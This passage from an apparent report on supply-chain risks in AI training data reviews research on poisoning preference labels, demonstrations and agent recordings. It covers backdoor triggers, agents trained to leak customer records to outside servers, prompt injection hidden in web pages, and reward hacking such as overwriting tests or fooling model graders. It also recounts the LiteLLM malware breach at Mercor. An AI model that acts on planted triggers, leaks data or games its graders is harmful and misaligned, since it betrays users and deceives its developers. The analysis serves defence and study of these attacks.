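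They also assumed that the developer reused the same questions in both stages and did not check for dishonest labels. Even so, they thought corrupting 5% of the data might be impractical. That is reasonable for a lone annotator on a large project, but less so for a subcontractor that supplies a whole team.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that annotators can usually change only rankings, and that a trigger word like "SUDO" is easy to spot. Their attacker only flips labels, with the aim of making the model's answers longer. Longer answers cost customers more because many providers charge by the token. From a public dataset of safety comparisons, they selected pairs in which the longer answer was ranked lower, the two answers were similarly safe and the difference in length was large. They flipped the labels on selected pairs amounting to 5% of the dataset, then trained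 the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result.

The model poisoned with carefully selected flips gave a longer answer than a clean model to 73% of test questions, compared with 57% for random flips of pairs in which the longer answer had lost. Average length rose from 63 tokens to 86. Careful selection was also less conspicuous because fewer answers were harmful (9.9%, against 13.7% with random flips and 7.4% for the clean model). The researchers then tried to use the ordinary word "How" at the start of a question as a trigger. Answers were longer for 70% of questions that began with "How" but also for 54% of those that did not, so the backdoor's effect was not confined to questions with the trigger.

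This attack requires access to the whole dataset, which an annotator rarely has, so a vendor's engineer or project manager is better placed to carry it out. But Wang and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need the developer's reward model, because a publicly available safety classifier worked about as well for choosing the pairs.

An attacker may also insert complete comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or Planned Parenthood, without any trigger. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of about 44,000 (4.6%), and also put their poisoned answers among the demonstrations. Their reward model had 3 billion parameters and their main model 11 billion. They had the main model write 32 answers to each question, trained it on the one with the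 highest score, and did this three times, rather than using PPO.

Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, meaning that mentions with the desired slant grew over the rounds and reached at least 10% of top-scoring answers. In most of the positive campaigns, the figure was at least 95%, even when the subject was unrelated to the question, which a developer would notice quickly. Negative campaigns were weaker, and several barely worked.

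Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that the two stages depend on each other. The attack succeeded whenever the main model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before the scoring rounds. When they re-scored the poisoned model's answers, a clean reward model seldom chose the promotional ones until they had become the majority. Buying demonstrations and comparisons from different vendors would therefore make this attack harder, provided the vendors do not use the same subcontractor.

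### Training directly on preferences

Developers can skip the reward model and train the main model on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with β × ln(p/p₀), where p is the answer's probability under the model being trained and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. A flipped label therefore directly makes the model more likely to write the worse answer.

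Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested whether this makes DPO easier to attack. They used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr, with a trigger and flipped labels, on three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they chose the poisoned examples at random, DPO was no easier to attack than PPO, and both attacks needed about 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned. But they could also choose the examples that would affect training most, which they found by training a model on the clean data and picking the comparisons where it most strongly favoured the preferred answer.

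With this selection, poisoning 0.5% of the examples was about as effective as poisoning 4% at random. GPT-4 rated the poisoned LLaMA-2's harmfulness at 3.42 and 3.43 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Selecting examples with the largest gap in reward had not similarly helped Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO. However, the most influential examples differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of the top 0.5%, and LLaMA-2 shared almost none with either. An annotator who does not know which model the developer will train would therefore find it hard to benefit from this selection.

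The trigger mattered even more than the selection of examples. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to make the model generally harmful, even when they selected the examples. They therefore recommend protecting the questions from tampering. An attacker who can't add a trigger has to flip thousands of labels instead of hundreds.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of models, covering 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one test, the researchers poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the question ended with "What do you think?". The average increase in these mentions over a clean model ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.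 Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 8 points for the smallest, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

In another test, they poisoned 5% of a different dataset to make answers worse when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell sharply in every model, but honesty fell much less. They also compared several variants of DPO and found that IPO was the most resistant, while rDPO, which was designed to cope with wrong labels, did little better than DPO. An algorithm built to handle scattered wrong labels may not help much against ones that all follow the same pattern.

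The choice of trigger could greatly change the result. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla 6 points more often with "What do you think?" and 97 points more often with "SUDO". The low scores in the main comparison are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The trigger also does not have to appear in the data in its exact form. After training on poisoned questions marked with the years 2024 and 2025, Llama-3-8b was just as unhelpful when the question gave 2026, and nearly as unhelpful for 2027, although a search of the dataset for "2027" would have found nothing.

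For very small amounts of poison, the curve Fu and colleagues fitted does not support their conclusion that even a small amount can change behaviour dramatically. The logarithm of how often Qwen-1.5-14b mentions Tesla rises linearly with the poisoned share of the data, so each extra percentage point multiplies mentions by about 4.7. By the same formula, poisoning 0.1% of the data would increase mentions by only 17%, from a very low starting point.

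### Mathematical limits on the attacker

Experiments can show that an attack works when a certain share of labels is corrupted, but they can't rule out a cleverer attack that needs a smaller share. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) looked for bounds that hold for every attack in a simplified setting. The attacker knows everything about the training, can invent any comparisons, and wants the trained model to behave almost exactly like a chosen target. The setting also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features.

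For RLHF with a single answer to each question, they proved that the best attack needs at most about

(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖)/0.278

added comparisons. Here n is the number of existing comparisons, ω is the list of feature weights that would make the target behaviour optimal, ‖ω‖ is its length, and λ is the strength of a term that keeps the weights small. The bound grows in proportion to the dataset. It is also very loose. With 100,000 existing comparisons and ‖ω‖ equal to 1, it allows about 720,000 added ones.

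Nika and colleagues also proved a lower bound for DPO, which is the kind of bound a defender wants. It grows with the square of the distance between the starting model and the target, but then subtracts n, so for a large enough dataset it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Neither method is safer in general, but they found that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. This is consistent with the finding that selected examples work unusually well against DPO, because the attack in that experiment only had to produce harmful answers, not one exact pattern of behaviour.

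Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a more limited attacker who, like a ranking annotator, can flip existing labels but cannot add anything. In the deposit example, an honest label pushed the gap up by 0.27 and a flipped one pushed it down by 0.73, a difference of exactly 1. The difference is 1 for any starting gap, because the two probabilities always add up to 1. Yang and colleagues proved a corresponding result for DPO in a simplified class of models, where each flip changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, however far training has gone.

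An attacker can therefore treat the flips as a set of fixed pushes and look for a combination that adds up to the required push. If g is the total pull of the clean data away from the attacker's target, the attack needs at least g/(2β) flips. With g at 100 and β at 0.1, the minimum is 500. Every honest comparison can add to g, so a larger clean dataset will usually raise the minimum. Some targets are unreachable because no combination of existing pairs pushes in the right direction. When a target is reachable, finding the smallest combination that works is computationally hard. These results come from simplified models and do not establish what percentage of flipped labels would be safe for a real language model.

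### How many annotators it would take

The table applies the experimental shares to a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, assuming that one person labels each pair and that a dishonest annotator poisons every label they submit. At three minutes per comparison, 1,000 labels would take 50 hours.

| Share poisoned | Labels | Annotators, at 1,000 labels each | Annotators, at 200 labels each | What happened at this share |
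|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 1, for half their work | 3 | Reward model reversed by a trigger (Rando and Tramèr); DPO backdoor with selected examples (Pathmanathan and colleagues) |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Promotion of a chosen subject, with poisoned demonstrations as well (Baumgärtner and colleagues) |
| 3% | 3,000 | 3 | 15 | DPO backdoors of very uneven strength (Fu and colleagues) |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5 | 25 | General backdoor after PPO (Rando and Tramèr); longer answers (Wang, Wu and colleagues) |
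| 25% | 25,000 | 25 | 125 | General harmfulness under DPO, without a trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) |

One determined annotator could thus corrupt a reward model, while a general backdoor in the finished model would take a small group, or one person with several accounts. If each attacker poisoned only a tenth of their work to avoid attention, the group would have to be ten times as large. Majority voting among several annotators would further increase the number of attackers needed. However, percentages may exaggerate the difficulty for large datasets, since in experiments with other kinds of training data, a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of the dataset's size.

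Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked at almost exactly this scale in *SAFER*, with about 102,000 comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the pairs that taught a reward model most about safety, then flipped the labels on those pairs, between 0.5% and 5% of all labels. The reward model's safety score dropped substantially, while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed. The attack used no trigger, so the share of labels flipped looks alarmingly small beside the 25% in the table. But they tested only reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that much of the damage can disappear before it reaches the main model.

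None of these experiments tested a model as large as today's leading ones. Most stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the mixed results for larger models in PoisonBench give no basis for predicting whether the leading models would be more or less vulnerable.

The experiments also drew their comparisons from one or two public datasets, while a developer may combine several vendors' work with its own staff's judgements and ratings by other models. If a vendor supplies a fifth of the comparisons, poisoning 5% of the total requires corrupting a quarter of that vendor's comparisons. Combining sources therefore makes a general attack harder to hide, but it protects less against a narrow one, because a single vendor may supply every comparison on a specialist subject.

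Finally, the researchers tested their models right after the poisoned training, but a developer may later train a model on more safety data. Clean examples could weaken a general tendency to give longer or more harmful answers. They are less likely to remove a backdoor, because people who don't know the trigger will rarely write examples that contain it.

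## Suppliers who plant examples in demonstrations, agent recordings and training environments

An annotator who only ranks answers depends on text that someone else wrote. A vendor of demonstrations, agent recordings or training environments controls both the question and the answer, so it can put a trigger anywhere and show the model what to do when the trigger appears. The experiments on preference labels mostly measured the attacker's effort as a percentage of the data. For whole examples, the best evidence suggests that the number of poisoned items matters more than the percentage, so small vendors have more power than their share of the data implies.

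### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

To compare the two measures, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training text grew in proportion to model size, usually at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time.

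The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the percentage, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to what most vendors sell than the experiments with gibberish in pretraining data. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, on a mixture of ordinary questions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that ended in a trigger and received a harmful answer. In one run, where 100 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned, the resulting model complied with 96% of harmful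 requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

The researchers then increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, which barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted this curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of about 80%, the formula gives k = 30 in a dataset of 1,000 and k = 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula describes only the range they tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

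They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack's success rate to pass 80%.

As with preference labels, the likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. This would explain why the attack took more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same step.

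### Why a vendor's share is a poor measure of its power

Suppose a vendor supplies 2,000 of the 100,000 demonstrations in a training set. If a backdoor requires 100 poisoned examples, the vendor has to corrupt 5% of its delivery. If it instead requires poisoning 2.5% of the whole dataset, the vendor would need 2,500 poisoned examples, more than it delivers.

If the developer buys another 900,000 clean demonstrations elsewhere, the vendor's share falls to 0.2%. Under the percentage rule, the vendor is now almost harmless. Under the fixed count, it still needs to corrupt only 5% of its delivery, or 100 demonstrations, which one annotator could write in a few weeks. A developer that checks only the vendors with the largest shares of the data could therefore miss a small vendor that can still plant enough examples.

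This argument depends on the fixed count, which has been shown for a few simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's leading ones. The count also depends on how the developer trains. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. The order of the data mattered too. The backdoor almost disappeared when they put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with 100,000 clean ones. Random mixing, which developers normally use, worked best for the attacker.

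The number of poisoned examples may not be what matters for every kind of attack, since experiments with a subtler one called Phantom Transfer found that the percentage mattered. Many researchers report only percentages, which leaves the question open. For instance, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack on models that reason step by step went from 0% success to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. A developer cannot tell from that figure alone whether the same examples would still work in a dataset ten times as large.

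The content of each example matters as well as the number of examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks that used just 10 poisoned examples to make a model insert a chosen kind of detail, such as a year or a name, when it performed a particular task. Mentioning the detail five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. When the detail was a year, the 10 examples contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, so a developer who searched the model's answers for those seven would have missed most of the effect. When the detail was a name, the models mainly repeated the two or three they had seen.

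Souly and colleagues did not establish that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and their small test suggested that it might not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later reported a backdoor that survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters after 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. It persisted through training on clean demonstrations, then training on preferences, then trial-and-error training with an automatic grader. Only one of two designs of poisoned document had this result, and the other produced a much weaker backdoor. The experiment held the poisoned percentage fixed, so it supports the claim that backdoors can last but does not show that 250 documents would be enough.

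### Agent recordings that teach a model to leak data

An agent is a model that writes text and also takes actions, such as clicking a button or looking up an order. Developers train agents on recordings, which pair what the agent saw at each step with what it did next. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who poses as a data provider and sells poisoned recordings to a developer.

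Their first test used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop. They collected about 4,000 recordings of successful work and poisoned some of them. In a poisoned recording, the agent looks up a customer and finds the trigger in the record, a dull privacy notice with a reference number. The agent sends the customer's name, address, payment methods and orders to an outside server, then completes the request. The second test used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and about 45,000 recorded steps. Its trigger was a passage about web accessibility, hidden in the page so that an agent would read it but a person would not see it. The poisoned action sent the user's goal to the attacker.

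In the shop, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, 80 made the agent leak in about 1% of test tasks, and 100 (2.5% of the data) made it leak in 97%. On the websites, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 454 poisoned steps (1% of the data), and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

These thresholds were neither constant nor proportional to dataset size. The web dataset was about 11 times as large as the shop dataset, but the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was not quite three times as large. The two tests differed in too many other ways to show how the threshold depends on dataset size. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed. But they did show that poisoned examples numbering in the low hundreds can teach a model to take a harmful action in the middle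 of a long task, not only to produce gibberish or switch languages.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned recordings in the shop data, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked in more than 99%. The 7-billion-parameter model also leaked in 82% of airline help-desk tasks, although all the poisoned recordings came from the shop.

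These agents would have looked like an improvement to a developer checking ordinary test scores. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning, 42% after fine-tuning on clean recordings, and 35% after fine-tuning on recordings with 5% poison. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned agents as matching the clean ones, which slightly overstates the result. But the gap may be chance, since a copy trained with ten times as much poison scored 39%. A developer who had only the poisoned delivery would also have no clean copy for comparison.

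Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, found a similar pattern in a much simpler setting. They fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts, and added about 100 examples that labelled genuine threats from a user called Alice as harmless. Both models then dismissed every threat from Alice, while their overall accuracy rose from about 18% to 83%. Clean training raised accuracy further, to 96% and 86%. However, one of the models still dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts after clean training, so the poisoned examples did not cause all of that failure.

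The table puts these counts beside the percentages.

| Behaviour | Examples in dataset | Poisoned examples | Share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | 1,000 | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% | Over 80% |
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% | Over 80% |
| Dismissing one user's alerts (Karlsen and Eilertsen) | About 1,100 | About 100 | 9% | 100% |
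| Leaking customer records (Boisvert and colleagues) | About 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Leaking a web user's goal (Boisvert and colleagues) | About 45,000 | 454 | 1% | 99% |

An agent can leak data only if it has a way to send it. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the damage depends on the permissions that the surrounding software gives the model. Blocking unknown servers would have stopped these leaks, but an attacker could respond by teaching the agent to misuse a tool it needs for its work, such as email.

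### Later training and safeguards

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether later training removes the backdoor. They took agents trained on heavily poisoned data (50% for the shop agents, 25% for the web agents) and trained them further on clean examples. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the shop agents still leaked in over 90% of tasks, and the web agents leaked every time.

This test favoured the attacker, because few real deliveries would be half poison. In the shop test, the main clean-up runs also used a tenth of the learning rate used in the poisoned training. A smaller clean-up run that trained only added layers at the original rate still left the leak rate at 100%.

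Clean-up worked better in Souly and colleagues' German experiment, where 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those examples paired German questions with English answers, so they directly opposed the planted behaviour. The clean recordings in the shop and airline tests did not oppose leaking in this way. A developer may therefore be able to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger, provided it guesses what the backdoor does.

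Trial-and-error training did not help either. Boisvert and colleagues took the agent with 5% poison and trained it on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, but the leak rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent had no occasion to leak data and could not be penalized for it. Even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked the data and then completed the order would have earned the full reward.

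The researchers also tried filtering the poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe text. On the shop recordings, the one that caught the most poisoned examples found 7.8% of them and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones. It reacted to addresses and card details, which fill shop recordings, whether or not anyone was stealing them. On the web data it flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. A different tool, which looks for unusual changes in a model's weights, caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks. These were off-the-shelf tools, and a filter built for this purpose might do better. Such a filter would have to compare each action with the user's request, because sending a customer's details somewhere can be legitimate.

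### Poisoned recordings that nobody edited

A vendor can also deliver poisoned recordings by accident. Many recordings now come from a strong "teacher" agent that works through websites and tools on its own, and a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate it. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, the bad action is recorded and enters the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

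In their shop version, a tool described as logging compliance checks returned an instruction to hand over the customer's details in 200 of the 4,000 recordings. The web version used a hidden notice that the agent had to "register" its goal with a server before the page would open. Other models labelled and rated the web recordings before any training, as they would in a real collection effort, and 1,242 poisoned examples got through, making up 2.3% of the data.

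Agents trained on the poisoned data followed the planted text in 100% of shop tasks and 92% of web tasks. That text was also the trigger, so part of the effect was ordinary prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in something it reads. Without the poisoned training, agents followed the same text in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks. The training made the attack much more reliable, but the attacker still had to get the text in front of the agent again.

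Some of these poisoned examples were easier to catch because the recordings contained an obvious attempt to give orders. One guardrail model found 69% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. That would have left more than 370 poisoned examples, above the 225 that had some effect in the earlier web test, but the researchers did not train a model on the remaining data.

Environment poisoning fits the definition of integrity poorly, because the recording is genuine. The named agent made it, and nobody has altered it since. Only the claim that it conforms to the specification can be false, and only if the specification requires the agent to act solely on the user's request. A vendor could truthfully guarantee that its staff never tampered with the file, but to rule out this attack, it would need to control or record everything the agent read, including other people's web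 pages.

### What a bought environment controls

The vendor of a training environment decides what information the model receives, which actions it can take and which results earn a reward, so the model can learn bad behaviour even if nobody plants a bad answer.

Suppose the grader in the bookkeeping task checks only that the ledger and the bank statement end with the same balance. The model can pass by finding and correcting the wrong entry, or by adding a line called "adjustment" for the missing amount. Suppose also that in 64 attempts it corrects the error once, adds an adjustment three times and fails 60 times. The grader gives the four passing attempts a score of 1 and the rest 0, for an average of about 0.06. A common training method reinforces each attempt according to how far it scores above the average, so it reinforces all four equally. Three quarters of that reinforcement goes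 to fudging the accounts, so the model will fudge them more often in the next round.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality in an environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. Barber and Denain heard of models that could look up the solution or, in a coding task, read a later version of the program with the bug already fixed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cruder tricks from earlier research, such as overwriting the tests or stopping the program early. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained one model across 147 environments, and the hacks they describe include leaked reference answers and lookup tables.

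Some graders are models, and an agent can learn to fool them. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that during training, an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into the text it submitted, which caused the model judging it to approve wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped this.

Environments can teach agents the wrong lesson in ways other than reward hacking. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes vendors' mistakes, drawing on years of training work that included Google's Gemini. One example is a fake sales database that returns old data when it is busy. The agent responds sensibly to that data, is penalized because the true state was different, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Another is a help desk that rewards the agent for marking a ticket "resolved" even if the customer still has the problem. If more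 than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, Auriel W advises fixing the environment before blaming the model. These are a practitioner's observations, with no counts to support them, but they explain how an honest vendor can sell a harmful environment.

### How often graders accept wrong answers

Commercial environments are mostly private, so outsiders cannot measure their flaws directly. The nearest evidence comes from public coding benchmarks, which have the same parts: a program with a fault, a request to fix it and tests to grade the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro*, from the data vendor Scale AI, is one of the best known. It describes all of its tasks as "human-verified" and as having enough context to be solvable.

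In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated process backed by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and experienced software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in a detail missing from the instructions. Others were too lax and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated process did so in 4.1%.

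These tasks were meant to measure models, and Scale AI may hold the environments it sells to a different standard. But the audit suggests that buyers can't rely much on the label "human-verified" unless the vendor says what people checked. In training, a test that is too strict would withhold reward from good work, while one that is too lax would reward bad work.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested how many tasks a model could cheat on by writing fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each fix against the correct one to confirm that it behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a fix for 22% of 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, the average was 58%. An environment that resists cheating by today's model may therefore be easy for the next one to cheat, which is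 a problem for developers that reuse environments across several model generations.

A separate audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) covered 1,860 tasks in which agents work through a command line. Three leading models, told to cheat, succeeded in 409 of them (22%). In the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, they succeeded in 47 of 89. Both audits measured what a model can do when asked to cheat. A model would probably find fewer of these gaps in ordinary training, but it makes many attempts at each task and gets a reward whenever it happens to find one.

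Repairs are slow and incomplete. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan could still cheat on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the new version. Having a model write the missing tests is also risky, since 62% of such tests in Rajan's experiment rejected the correct fix.

### From faulty graders to trained models

Rajan also found wrong fixes in the 5,016 recordings used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each recording had been kept because its fix passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes alongside the correct ones, and 19% gave a different result on a case that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. One wrong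 fix detected the random numbers that the test used and returned prepared answers. Another removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens.

The coding agent learned from those examples, but Rajan did not measure how they affected it. Rajan cites a comparison on basic programming problems in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.2 points. But Wang and colleagues had found that models that learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive. Both findings could be true, since a test of programming skill would not detect a change in honesty.

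Cheating can also spread to tasks with different flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two open models on examples of exploits and testing them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, one still used exploits in about a quarter of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. This matters for developers that reuse successful attempts from an environment as demonstrations, because a faulty grader will have marked the cheats as successes.

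### Graders that are rigged on purpose

None of these audits looked for sabotage, so this account of dishonest vendors is inference. A rigged grader would probably look much like a careless one. In the simulated accounting program, for example, a vendor could add a "backup" button that sends the client's ledger to an outside address. In tasks for one type of client, the grader would give full marks only if the model balanced the books and pressed the button. The instructions could mention that backups are good practice, so that the model would try the button early on. The model would learn to send that type of client's accounts to an outsider, but a reviewer would see a plausible office rule.

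Like a corrupted reward model, and unlike planted demonstrations, this method can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally, so the vendor has to make the bad action likely without making it look suspicious. But the vendor does not have to supply any examples of the action, so a developer who searched the delivery for bad answers would find none. To catch the problem, the developer would have to read the grader, or run the task and look at what the high-scoring attempts had in common.

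In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, which often led to broader misbehaviour. Their graders rewarded errors throughout the training. A vendor would more likely rig a few tasks among thousands of honest ones from other firms, and it is not known how many rigged tasks would be needed to cause similar misbehaviour. The results for planted recordings suggest that honest tasks would offer little protection if they never involved the same type of client as the rigged ones. Those results may not apply to rewards, however, because a recording shows the model exactly what to do, while a reward only indicates that something worked.

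## Vendors that are hacked, infiltrated or have divided interests

A vendor can deliver a rigged grader in good faith if an intruder edits the grader's bookkeeping rubric in storage after review. An employee hired under a false identity could make the same edit, and so could a manager who wanted to favour another customer.

### What intruders gain by reading and by writing

An intruder with read access to a vendor's files can find out what a developer is trying to improve and how its graders assign scores, and sell this to a rival. An intruder with write access can also change what the model learns. Several backdoors required a hundred or so poisoned examples, which an annotator might need weeks to write but an intruder with a script could insert in seconds.

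Reading the data also helps an intruder poison it more effectively later. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned comparisons when they chose the most influential ones. Choosing them required the whole dataset, which an annotator seldom sees but an intruder may be able to copy. The intruder would still have to guess which model the developer will train.

| What the intruder reaches | Gain from reading it | Gain from changing it |
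|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Learns the developer's plans and the expected style | Honest annotators produce the altered data themselves |
| Finished items | Can copy the dataset and pick the most influential items | Can plant poisoned examples after the review |
| Graders | Learns what earns marks | Can reward a harmful action |
| Records about annotators | Can find people to bribe or impersonate | Can readmit someone the vendor has banned |

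Access to read data often comes with access to change it. A stolen database password may let its holder read records, change them or both, depending on the permissions the vendor has set. Password theft can therefore threaten the data's integrity even if the thief only meant to copy files.

### How intruders got into Mercor

In March 2026 intruders broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI models. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malware in it. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its release process, which is probably how the group got access.

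TeamPCP then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and stayed up for about 40 minutes. The malware searched for database passwords, keys to cloud services and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran every time Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

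The Next Web and the first lawsuit over the breach both date the release to March 27. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, puts the intruder's access between March 24 and 30. Mercor was one of many victims of the LiteLLM attack, which took secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK cited in Krebs's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026).

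Users who had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had set their software to install one fixed version, did not receive the malicious versions. Pinning also matters for training environments, because they often contain other people's software. If a vendor had built an environment during those 40 minutes and installed the newest LiteLLM, the environment would have contained malware that could run on the developer's machines. Nobody has reported such a delivery.

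### What was reported stolen, and how customers responded

Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, soon claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, although security researchers thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

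Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data. The Next Web breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It presents the total as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported two days later that Mercor had not confirmed it. Martin's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (2026) reported that Australian investigators later estimated that TeamPCP's whole campaign led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes. Lapsus$ claimed more than 13 times that amount from Mercor alone. The investigators' estimate is a minimum, so it cannot disprove the claim, but an extortion gang has reason to exaggerate.

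For Mercor's customers, exposure of their methods was a greater risk than exposure of interview videos. Wired reported that the breach might have revealed how they selected data, instructed annotators and planned training. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its proprietary training data had been exposed. The Next Web mentioned an investigation at Anthropic without giving details, and said the company had not commented publicly on its own exposure by April 4. Meta made no public statement either, so its pause is known only from press reports.

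### Mercor's account

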